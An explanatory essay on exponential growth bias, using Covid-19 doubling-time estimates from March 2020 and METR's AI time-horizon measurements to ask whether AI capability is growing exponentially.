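# Is AI capability growing exponentially? Judging trends that look slow before they look sudden

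## Exponential growth and why people misjudge it

AI capability means which tasks AI systems can complete, how hard those tasks are, and how reliably the systems complete them. Researchers track it over time with test scores, composite indices and estimates of the length of task a model can finish, and some of them describe the trend as exponential. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant factor in each equal stretch of time, so that it doubles at a fixed interval. People often use the word to mean little more than "fast", but exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 2% interest, for example, double about every 35 years. Even fast exponential growth adds little in absolute terms for a long while and then a great deal, which makes it hard to judge from recent changes alone.

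### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period. An S-curve (also known as a logistic or sigmoid curve) is nearly exponential at first and then slows towards a ceiling. Superexponential growth has a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. With t for time and a for the starting value, the formulas are:

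- linear: y = a + ct, where c is the amount added per period
- exponential: y = a × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time
- S-curve: y = K / (1 + (K/a − 1) × 2^(−t/d)), where K is the ceiling and d is roughly the doubling time at the start
- superexponential: y = a × 2^(t/d + qt²), where a larger q makes the doubling time shrink faster

The table starts every curve at 1, with c = 1, d = 1, a ceiling of 100 and q = 1/20.

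| Period | Linear | Exponential | S-curve | Superexponential |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39.3 | 223 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72.1 | 2,353 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 32,768 |

At period 2 the exponential is at 4 and the S-curve is at 3.9, a gap too small to detect given ordinary measurement error. By period 10 the exponential is eleven times as high as the S-curve. The S-curve grows fastest at its inflection point, where it reaches half the height of its ceiling, here between periods 6 and 7. Until about then, an observer has little evidence in the data that a ceiling exists.

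Other formulas also give superexponential growth. An extreme example is the hyperbola y = a/(1 − t/T), in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before and y goes to infinity at time T. No physical quantity can do that, so a hyperbola can describe a process only for a while. Plain exponentials have a similar but milder limitation. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, remark that most or all processes modeled as exponential have a limited carrying capacity, so a logistic model may fit better in the long run.

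A quantity that grows by a fraction r in each period doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + r) periods. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gives a shortcut called the rule of 72, by which something that grows by x% a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks. At 9%, the rule gives 8 weeks and the exact formula gives 8.04. He adds that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand.

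On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth gradually flattens, an S-curve runs straight and then levels off, and superexponential growth bends upwards. The scale also shows the difference between a one-off gain and a higher growth rate, which people easily confuse. A one-off gain of 50% raises the whole line without changing its slope, whereas a higher growth rate makes the line steeper, so it eventually overtakes the raised one. Kucharski made this point in January 2021, when he explained why a Covid-19 variant that spreads 50% more easily would soon cause more deaths than one that is 50% more deadly.

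### A drop of water in Wembley Stadium

Kucharski's main illustration is a drop of water that falls inside Wembley Stadium and doubles in size every minute. He assumes a drop of 0.05 millilitres and a stadium of 4 million cubic metres, and calculates that the stadium fills in 46 minutes (46.2 to one decimal place).

| Minutes | Water | Share of the stadium |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 52 litres | 0.000001% |
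| 30 | 54 m³ | 0.001% |
| 40 | 55,000 m³ | 1.4% |
| 43 | 440,000 m³ | 11% |
| 45 | 1.76 million m³ | 44% |
| 46 | 3.52 million m³ | 88% |

After 40 minutes, with 87% of the time gone, the stadium is about 1.4% full. Suppose a spectator notices the water then, works out that about 27,500 cubic metres arrived in the last minute, and assumes the inflow will stay the same. The spectator would expect the stadium to take another two hours and 24 minutes to fill, but it takes only a little over six minutes.

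The water follows the same rule in the fortieth minute as in the first, and on a logarithmic scale the whole process is one straight line. It seems to take off because we compare it with the size of the stadium. An Olympic swimming pool of 2,500 cubic metres would fill about ten and a half minutes before the stadium, when the same amount of water would fill only 0.06% of the stadium. A claim that growth "suddenly took off" therefore needs checking, because it may describe the process or only the size of the container.

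Raising the limit on exponential growth delays reaching it by less time than one would think. NSTA's *exponential growth and doubling time*, a teaching page for American science classes, describes bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At 11:55 they occupy 3% of it. If they gain three more empty bottles at 11:59 and keep doubling at the same rate, they fill all four by 12:02, only two minutes after they would have filled the first.

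Both puzzles give the doubling rule at the start. In practice, an observer has to work out the rule from a few data points and then decide whether it will continue to hold. Most of the experiments on misjudged growth study that harder task.

### The experiments

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* takes its definition from the economists Stango and Zinman: "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively."

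In a classic 1975 study, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so continued exponential growth leads to about 22,000. Nine in ten participants answered with less than half the exponential value.

Two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar modelled such answers in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. A series that grows as y = e^(bx) multiplies by e^b each year, but people behave as though the yearly multiplier were αe^(βb). Here α stands for a general willingness to write down large figures, and β is the share of the exponent that people take into account. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If α is 1, a person extending the series above from 148 would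 reach about 400 after five years when reading numbers, and about 180 when reading a graph.

A low answer may not be a mistake, because five numbers do not determine a curve and nobody had told the participants that the growth was exponential. In 1977 G. V. Jones suggested that people were fitting a polynomial, a sum of powers of time, which eventually grows more slowly than an exponential. The simplest polynomial through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches 2,625 four years later, compared with about 8,100 for the exponential.

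Wagenaar and Timmers tested the suggestion in 1978, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If it were right, people who saw more points would give higher estimates, because more points call for a polynomial with more terms, which climbs faster. The experimenters showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. The students who saw three numbers gave estimates about three times as high as those who saw seven. The experimenters took this to mean that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink when the values lie closer together. Jones's objection therefore does not describe what people do, but it is still true that a forecast depends on the curve the forecaster assumes as well as on the data.

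The odd effect of closely spaced observations matters for anyone who follows a trend from week to week. Wagenaar and Timmers also found it in displays without numbers. Their 1979 study consisted of three experiments on duckweed spreading over a pond, and people still underestimated the growth in this familiar setting.

Kucharski guesses that people misjudge exponential growth because they are used to linear relationships. A bath that runs twice as long uses twice the water, and twice as much petrol costs twice as much. He cites research, which he found in a book by Alex Bellos, on how people place numbers along a line. Some Amazonian villagers space them by ratio, with 1 as far from 2 as 4 is from 8. American kindergarteners do something similar, but by second grade they have switched to even spacing. If that is right, people learn to think linearly, though schooling does not seem to undo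 the habit, since the bias also appears among people with advanced training in mathematics.

The coronavirus let psychologists test how people judge real growth that they had reason to care about. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with American participants in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people estimated the total number of US cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Since their early guesses were too high, they were misjudging how fast the outbreak grew, not simply underestimating its size.

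### What reduced the error

In their second study, Lammers and colleagues gave half the participants a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that the number of patients was doubling every three days. The warned group's estimates followed the true curve more closely, though still imperfectly, and the group was more favourable to social distancing. Because the warning both described the bias and gave the growth rate, the study cannot separate the effects of the two. A later German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, also found that a short educational message reduced the bias.

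The third study removed that ambiguity. Every participant learned the current number of cases and the doubling time of three days, then estimated the number about two weeks ahead. One group answered at once. The other first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and its final estimate was 173% higher, or 2.7 times as high. Wagenaar and his colleagues had found that year-by-year extrapolation did not help, but the results probably differ because the participants had different information. In the older experiments, people had to infer the growth factor from the data, got it too low, and repeated the same low factor at every step. Lammers's participants knew the factor, and each step matched one doubling. Working in steps seems to help people calculate growth at a known rate, but not to correct a rate they have misjudged. It also doesn't account for changes in the doubling time,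 and a higher estimate is better only if the growth continues.

Stating growth as a doubling time has similar support. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele found a much smaller bias with doubling times than with growth rates. They described a hypothetical country with 974 cases, which would have about a million cases after 30 days at 26% growth a day and about 13,000 at 9%. They gave some participants the daily rates and others the equivalent doubling times, roughly three and eight days. They also asked some participants how many cases the slower growth would avoid, and others how much time it would gain before the count reached a million. The correct answer to the question about time is about 50 days, and the median participant who was asked that question got it right.

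People also extrapolate better when the series falls instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, for which the correct value five years later is 3. The best quarter of the students now extrapolated correctly, and the median β rose from about 0.20 to between 0.54 and 0.65. In a falling series the big changes come first, so the observer has already seen most of the change. Many rising quantities can be restated as falling ones. For example, land per person falls as a population grows, and the amount of petrol a dollar buys falls as prices rise.

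Evidence on graphs is more mixed. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that its 521 participants extended linear trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 volunteers saw 20 days of a made-up epidemic on a linear or a logarithmic scale and estimated the count on day 30. The University of Salzburg's *Covid-19: how to clearly communicate the significance of exponential growth*, which presents the work of psychologists Florian Hutzler and Stefan Hawelka, concludes that logarithmic graphs can make such growth understandable. But *The exponential growth bias in graphs* found that either scale can badly mislead readers in the wrong context. That seems plausible, because a straight line on a logarithmic axis looks like steady, unremarkable progress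 to anyone who has not read the axis.

### Why AI is harder to judge than an infection

These experiments all have a right answer because they involve something countable. Each infected person is one case, so 2,000 cases are twice 1,000, even when testing misses some. AI capability has no natural unit. Calling one model twice as capable as another is meaningless until someone chooses what to count, and the usual choices behave quite differently.

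A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models, often by the percentage they get right. A percentage cannot pass 100, so it cannot keep doubling, however quickly models improve. An index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Its scale is a convention, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80. The research organisation METR uses a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by the minutes or hours the task takes a skilled human. A time horizon has no built-in ceiling, so it can keep doubling.

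An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every year, and each doubling adds 10 points to an index and triples the odds that the model solves a typical item on some benchmark.

| Year | Task length | Index | Benchmark score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 minute | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 minutes | 120 | 10% |
| 4 | 16 minutes | 140 | 50% |
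| 6 | 64 minutes | 160 | 90% |
| 8 | 256 minutes | 180 | 99% |

Each row describes a single model. Task length grows exponentially, the index grows linearly, and the benchmark score follows an S-curve. A person who watched only the benchmark would see two years of little change, then a leap from 10% to 90%, and then apparent stagnation, even though the underlying pace never changed. Whether AI capability is growing exponentially can be answered only for a specific measure, for example by asking whether this time horizon has doubled at a fixed interval since 2019.

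The choice of measure is still not arbitrary. An employer who wants to know how much work a model could take over has good reason to prefer a measure in hours, though a four-hour task is not necessarily twice as hard or twice as valuable as a two-hour task. Some findings also hold across different measures. If the doubling time of task length in the example abruptly halved in year 3, the index would start to climb twice as fast that year, and the benchmark score would steepen too. A sharp bend appears at the same date on each measure, even though the overall shapes of the curves differ, unless a measure is so close to its ceiling that it can barely rise.

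## Covid-19 in early 2020 and the comparison with AI

Several writers have compared the present state of AI to Covid-19 in February 2020, when the virus was spreading quickly but had reached few people outside China. The epidemic is a good test case because we now know roughly how fast it grew, which estimates were wrong and what ended the first wave.

### Why an epidemic grows exponentially and why it stops

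The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. Its value at the start of an outbreak, before anyone has become immune or changed their habits, is R₀. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and shrinks once it is below 1. In late March 2020 the UK's advisers put the reproduction number at 2.6 to 2.8. At 2.7, 100 infections lead to 270 new ones, those lead to 729, and the tenth round adds about two million. At 0.9, the same 100 infections lead to only 35 new ones in the tenth round.

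The doubling time also depends on how long each round takes. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, write the number of infected people in the early phase as

I(t) = I₀ × e^((R₀ − 1)(r + μ)t)

Here I₀ is the number infected at the start, t is the time in days, and r and μ are the daily rates at which infected people recover and die. The number infected doubles every ln 2 / ((R₀ − 1)(r + μ)) days. Suppose people stay infectious for seven days on average, so that r + μ is 1/7. The number then doubles every 4.9 days if each person infects two others (R₀ = 2), and every 2.9 days if each infects 2.7.

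This formula holds only while almost everyone can still catch the disease. As people become immune, fewer of an infected person's contacts can catch it, so R falls in proportion to the share of the population still susceptible. When that share falls to 1/R₀, R reaches 1 and the number of people infected at any one time stops rising. For an R₀ of 2.7, this happens once 63% of the population has had the disease, if immunity lasts and everyone mixes evenly. Total infections therefore roughly follow an S-curve.

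People can also bring R down much earlier by meeting less, whether by choice or by law. The first wave of Covid-19 ended this way in most countries. Castro and colleagues note that in July 2020 the number of infected people still seemed small in most countries compared with the number who could catch the virus. The ceiling of the first wave therefore depended on what governments and citizens did while cases were rising, so nobody could have predicted it from the early data.

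### The UK's doubling time in March 2020

On 8 March 2020 the UK had 273 confirmed cases and two deaths, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report, as quoted by the socialist news site WSWS (2025). Life mostly went on as normal. The Cheltenham racing festival ran from 10 to 13 March (BBC News, *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*). By 12 March there were 590 cases and ten deaths. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people could not conceptualise how such small numbers would become very large ones in an extremely short time, which is a fair description of exponential growth bias.

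The government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) knew that the growth was exponential but got the rate wrong. On 13 March, SAGE noted that its data ran five to seven days late and that the UK had more cases than it had expected, but it kept its estimate of the time to the peak broadly unchanged (*SAGE 15 minutes*, 2020). On 16 March, it estimated that cases might be doubling every five to six days (*SAGE 16 minutes*, 2020). On 18 March, it considered five to seven days a reasonable assumption (*SAGE 17 minutes*, 2020).

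Lower estimates were already circulating. *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?* (Peston, 2020) reported that Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist on SAGE, gave a doubling time of 4.3 days on 17 March. On 20 March Whitty told COBR, the government's emergency committee, that infections would probably double every four to five days, according to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The same day, SPI-M-O, the modelling group that advised SAGE, put the doubling time for intensive care cases at three to five days in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020). On 23 March SAGE moved to an estimate of three to four days for intensive care patients (*SAGE 18 minutes*, 2020). The government announced a national lockdown that evening.

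Evidence of faster growth was available the day before SAGE settled on a doubling time of five to seven days. Confirmed cases rose from 273 on 8 March to 1,950 on 17 March, doubling every 3.2 days. With a doubling time of five days, they would have reached only about 950. But confirmed cases also rise when laboratories test more people. If the share of infections that tests detect doubled over two weeks, a true doubling time of five days would look like 3.7. SAGE therefore had reason to treat the raw count with caution, but the gap was large enough to need explaining. Intensive care admissions, which depend less on how many people get tested, also suggested faster growth, although people reach intensive care well after they catch the virus.

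A difference of two or three days in doubling time has a large effect on case numbers over time because growth compounds. The table gives the factor by which cases multiply at each doubling time.

| Doubling time | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 3 weeks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 days | 2.2 | 5.0 | 11 |
| 5 days | 2.6 | 7.0 | 18 |
| 4 days | 3.4 | 11 | 38 |
| 3 days | 5.0 | 25 | 128 |

On 16 March SAGE thought there might be 5,000 to 10,000 new cases a day, though it called this estimate very uncertain. It expected to wait two to three weeks before it could see the effect of any new measure. After three weeks of growth, new cases would reach 92,000 to 184,000 a day if they doubled every five days, or 640,000 to 1.28 million a day if they doubled every three.

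A wrong doubling time also distorts the estimate of where an epidemic stands today. If the latest data are six days old, someone who assumes cases double every five days will multiply them by 2.3 to get the current figure. If cases are actually doubling every three days, the right factor is 4. SAGE's comparison with Italy also left the number of cases very uncertain. On 18 March it placed the UK two to four weeks behind Italy, and with a three-day doubling time, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 25 in the number of cases.

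Accounts differ on when SAGE noticed how fast the epidemic was doubling. Patrick Vallance, who chaired SAGE, told a committee of MPs in July 2020 that its modellers had seen the doubling time fall to three days in mid-March, and that this had changed SAGE's advice. SAGE did call for more social distancing "as soon as possible" on 16 March, but it recorded a doubling time of five to six days that day. Its minutes contain no estimate as low as three days until 23 March.

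The Inquiry's modelling implies that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths up to 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%, if a mandatory lockdown had begun on 16 March instead of 23 March, according to the BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*. That reduction is smaller than a week of unchecked growth might suggest, since infections that double every three days increase fivefold in a week. The advisory restrictions of 16 March probably explain much of the difference. By the weekend before the lockdown, the number of people passing through London's transport hubs had already fallen by 80% to 90%.

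The misjudged doubling time explains only part of the delay. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the Inquiry found government scientists had underestimated how quickly the virus was spreading. But SAGE was already asking for faster action on 16 March, when it still believed in the slower rate. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the chair, Heather Hallett, concludes that lockdowns became inevitable because of the "acts and omissions" of all four UK governments. The governments delayed again even after this experience of exponential growth. When the more contagious Alpha variant appeared in late 2020, they waited until infections had reached a critical level, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

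### Why the peak was so hard to date

Castro and colleagues studied when cases in Spain would peak once restrictions were in place, and concluded that the timing could not be forecast precisely. They added confinement to the standard model of an epidemic. People enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a daily rate p, for instance because they have essential jobs or break the rules. The share of people who are still mixing settles at p/(p + q), and the reproduction number at R₀ × p/(p + q).

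If that number is below 1, the outbreak shrinks. If it is above 1, growth slows for a while and then becomes exponential again with a longer doubling time. With one set of mid-range values from their Spanish estimates, active cases double every 1.7 days at first and eventually every 31 days. The curve bends downwards in both cases, so an observer cannot tell from the bend whether the measures are strong enough.

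The date of the peak is extremely sensitive near the boundary between the two outcomes. The next table applies their formula for that date to the same set of values, changing only the rate at which people leave confinement.

| Share leaving confinement each day | Days from confinement to peak |
|---:|---:|
| 0.10% | 54 |
| 0.20% | 62 |
| 0.30% | 87 |
| 0.32% | 122 |
| 0.35% | no peak |

"No peak" here means that cases keep rising until the disease starts to run out of people to infect. The forecast depends on knowing this rate to a few hundredths of a percentage point, and no government can measure it that precisely.

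The researchers' model, fitted to Spanish data up to 29 March, matched the past well, but it gave only a 26% probability that the existing confinement would produce a peak, and the possible dates varied widely. The peak came around 18 April. That doesn't prove the 26% wrong, because events with that probability happen about a quarter of the time. The estimate also assumed the existing confinement, and Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended. The researchers think the tightening may have played an important role.

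Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. The team used their own model to generate artificial data with no errors or gaps, choosing parameter values for which confinement fails. Fitting the model to the growth phase of these data still gave a 3% chance that confinement would succeed, and a wide range of possible paths. Adding days of data did not always narrow the range. Even after the real peak, estimates of when Spain would fall below 1,000 cases spanned about three months.

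Other forecasters were more confident. In March 2020, López and Rodó published a model of the Spanish outbreak, which Castro and colleagues cite as a case of very precise predictions that needed revision once new data arrived. The UK's pandemic advisers found similar limits in their own short-term projections. In a technical report for the government, they describe these as useful when hospital admissions were rising in autumn 2020, but volatile when a wave was turning, and unable to predict the precise timing or scale of a peak.

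Earlier epidemics suggest the same. In the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, the method in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* could identify each turning point only five to ten days after it happened. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

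At least one forecast appears to have succeeded. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports that the turning point came on 13 April 2022, as predicted in a forecast finished on 10 April. But three days is a short lead, and a forecaster who got the date wrong would have had less reason to write it up. Shanghai's lockdown was also exceptionally strict, which may have kept the outbreak well away from the boundary where small differences matter most.

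The Spanish work is relevant to any attempt to estimate the ceiling of a rising curve, including by fitting S-curves to AI data. A logistic curve always has a ceiling, so fitting one to a series that has begun to bend will always produce an estimate of where growth stops. It cannot represent growth that slows and then continues, which was one of the two possible outcomes in Spain.

### The writers who compare AI with Covid

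Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI firm Faculty, compares AI with Covid-19 in a newspaper column, *Like Covid, we ignore AI exponentials at our peril*. He recalls that in February 2020 it seemed early to act, and that before long the health service was at risk and lockdown was unavoidable. His evidence for AI is a paper by METR, which found that the length of task AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. He says models at the time could complete two-hour tasks, and he expects them to complete month-long projects within five to seven years. His forecast is more cautious than the trend, which would go from two hours to a month of work in under four years if it continued. He adds that the trend holds best for well-defined tasks with plenty of data, and that it depends on continued heavy investment.

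Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* on his own website in September 2025. He compares reactions to AI with those in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when politicians and journalists kept treating the pandemic as a remote possibility after the trend had made its scale clear. He thinks people now see AI systems make mistakes and wrongly conclude that the systems will never match humans at the work, or will have only a minor effect.

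The blog essay *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* reports that the philosopher Will MacAskill has used the same analogy. Early in 2020, many people in the effective altruism movement, to which MacAskill belongs, predicted that the virus would infect millions, while the press was reassuring readers that only about 300 people outside China had caught it. According to the essay, the people who predicted this correctly did so because they followed the growth rate and ignored the current total.

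That explanation leaves out outbreaks that grew quickly and then stopped. SARS, which is caused by a related coronavirus, spread in Toronto, levelled off, spread again and then ended after roughly 250 cases. Someone who extended the early trend would have been badly wrong. A fair test of the method would have to count such outbreaks as well as Covid-19. The essay concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid-19, but it finds no strong argument for expecting a plateau.

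The essay also contains a small slip that shows how easily these calculations go wrong. It gives the doubling time of AI task length as seven months, then rounds this to "twice a year" and arrives at a millionfold increase in a decade. Doubling every seven months would give about a 145,000-fold increase over the same period. The one-month difference in doubling time changes the answer by a factor of seven, about the size of SAGE's error over three weeks.

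The most widely read version of this comparison came from Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asks readers to think back to February 2020 and writes that AI is in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid". In the abridged text that Fortune published, his main evidence is his own job. He says he describes the software he wants, leaves for four hours, and returns to find it finished. He expects lawyers, accountants and other office workers to have the same experience within one to five years, perhaps less. His account of what he saw may be accurate, but it covers one kind of work, comes from someone with a financial interest in AI, and gives no growth rate that a reader could check.

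### Objections from Coogan and from Chilson and Frazier

John Coogan, co-host of the technology show TBPN, replied to Shumer in *AI Is Not Covid* on the day Fortune ran the essay. He objects that Covid infections had to follow a logistic curve because there are only eight billion people to infect. He accepts that AI is growing exponentially and thinks that, measured by energy use, it has a great deal of room to keep growing. But he expects its effects on ordinary life to come as a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust.

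Coogan is right about the logistic curve, but this barely weakens the warning. If the UK had done nothing for three weeks after 16 March, and infections had doubled every three days from SAGE's estimated starting point, between 4% and 8% of the population would have caught the virus by the end. Growth would hardly have begun to slow for lack of people to infect, and the hospitals would have been full long before. A ceiling is reassuring only if growth reaches it before the harm occurs. Coogan's account of the curve is also too simple. He has infections growing exponentially until about 2022, although Spain's first wave peaked in April 2020.

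Coogan's stronger point is that AI affects people unevenly. Anyone could catch Covid, so it made sense to warn everyone. He argues that patients still want a human surgeon and parents won't leave their children with a robot, so he doubts that knowing about the latest coding tools would help a surgeon or a teacher much in February 2026. One of his readers replied that AI is a "reverse COVID", which threatens people who work at a screen and largely spares those who work with their hands or face to face. The reader agrees that the effects are uneven but still sees reason for some people to be alarmed. This view also fits Shumer's essay better than Coogan's summary does, because Shumer mostly warns about work done on a computer.

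Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, of the Abundance Institute, object to the attitude that the comparison encourages. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing* (2026), they agree that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but they reject the picture of AI as something that happens to people and that they can only wait out. They argue that anyone can direct these tools, and give examples such as a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and a journalist who saves ten hours of work. They fear that frightening messages will push legislators into restricting a useful technology.

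Chilson and Frazier acknowledge that Shumer has since said he did not mean to scare people, but they doubt that anyone could open with a deadly pandemic and expect not to. They make his advice sound more defensive than it is. He does suggest building up savings and avoiding new debt, but he mostly advises people to use AI, including an hour of experimenting every day. Their argument also doesn't account for how much less say workers have over whether an employer or a competitor uses AI than over whether they use it themselves.

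### How far the comparison holds

AI capability lacks the natural unit that infections have, but the UK was counting only confirmed cases, not all infections. It had confirmed 1,950 cases in total by 17 March, when SAGE thought there might be several times that many new cases every day. An incomplete count can still give the right doubling time if it misses the same share throughout. Likewise, if test tasks are easier than real work by a constant factor, the trend in task length will still give the right doubling time, but if the gap widens as tasks get longer, the trend will overstate growth. Warner's caveat about well-defined tasks is a reason to check for this.

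The comparison is weakest on what drives the growth. Infected people infect others, so the number of cases today directly determines the number next week. That mechanism justified extending the curve even when the UK had only a few hundred cases. AI models improve because companies buy more computing power and researchers find better methods. The essay that reports MacAskill's analogy estimates that computing power and the efficiency of the methods have each grown more than threefold a year. This growth has been steady, but it depends on continued investment and new ideas, so the trend could break for reasons the curve doesn't show. AI would have a feedback loop more like that of an epidemic if models substantially sped up their own development.

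Limits are also harder to identify for AI. In March 2020, an epidemiologist could calculate from R₀ roughly how many people would have to catch the virus before it declined on its own. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI, because we do not know whether money, electricity, data or the methods themselves will limit progress first. People slowed Covid by staying at home as it spread, whereas investors may well speed up AI progress by putting in more money as models improve. Public alarm or regulation could instead slow AI progress, so the overall effect of people's responses is uncertain.

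AI also leaves much more time to react. An epidemic that doubles every three days would have doubled five times in the 15 days from 8 to 23 March. At Warner's seven-month doubling time, AI task length would take almost three years to double five times. In three weeks, the epidemic would grow 128-fold and AI task length by about 7%. Infections also led to hospital admissions within weeks, whether or not anyone was ready, whereas companies have to adopt AI before it changes much of their work. Shumer himself expects the effects to take some time to spread through the economy. The extra time helps only if people use it, and if the economic effects start slowly, rapid growth in AI's abilities could be harder to notice.

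Finally, more infections meant more deaths. A roughly stable share of infected people became seriously ill, so forecasts of cases could also be used to forecast harm, at least until treatment improved or hospitals ran out of beds. AI has no such ratio. A model that can do a day's work unaided might save a small firm, put a clerk out of work or help a criminal, and we can't tell which from the length of the task. Chilson and Frazier have a stronger argument than Shumer on this point. A doubling time for AI can help to estimate when a system will be able to do a certain kind of work, but predicting what happens then requires evidence about who uses the system and for what.

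## METR's time horizons, 2019 to 2026

The seven-month doubling time that Warner cites comes from a March 2025 METR paper. METR has since added newer models and longer tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian credit the resulting chart with convincing many people that AI is advancing exponentially.

A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In a later note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, warns that the figure is not how long a model can work on its own. When models solve a task, they usually finish much faster than a person would.

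### How METR calculates a time horizon

The task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, TH1.1, has 228 tasks, such as looking up a fact, writing a function or training a classifier. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. METR then works in five steps:

1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one, two and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.
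2. Each AI model attempts each task several times, usually eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve to each model's results, with the chance of success on one axis and the logarithm of task length on the other.
4. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%. These are the model's two time horizons.
5. It plots the logarithms of the horizons of frontier models against their release dates and draws the best straight line through them. The slope gives the doubling time.

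The curve in the third step, as METR defines it, is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

This logistic curve describes one model at one time, and it falls because longer tasks are harder. Its shape has nothing to do with whether progress will level off. Release dates enter only in the last step, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing in the calculation makes the growth come out exponential.

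Some tasks are similar, so METR groups its tasks into 79 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate its uncertainty, METR repeats the fit many times, each time redrawing the families, tasks and attempts at random. It publishes the middle 95% of the results as its interval.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

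In February 2026 METR estimated the time horizons of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. These two figures give a β of 0.53 and determine the whole curve.

| Task length for a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---:|---:|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour 3 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 14 hours 30 minutes | 50% |
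| 30 hours | 41% |

The curve falls slowly, so a longer horizon improves the success rate only modestly. With the same β, a model with twice the horizon would complete 59% of the 14.5-hour tasks instead of 50%, and 74% of the four-hour tasks instead of 66%. Kwa similarly writes that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. He adds that some work is worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR cannot measure horizons at that level, because a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

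A slowly falling curve also makes the 50% point hard to locate. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, and at 30 hours the model would still succeed about 40% of the time. METR therefore has no data on tasks long enough that the model nearly always fails, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve at shorter lengths.

METR corrected one mistake in the shape of these curves on 3 March 2026. Its software had penalized steep curves, a technique called regularization, which made every curve a little flatter than the data warranted. Without the penalty, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes. According to a research note Alexander Barry wrote for METR later that month, the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

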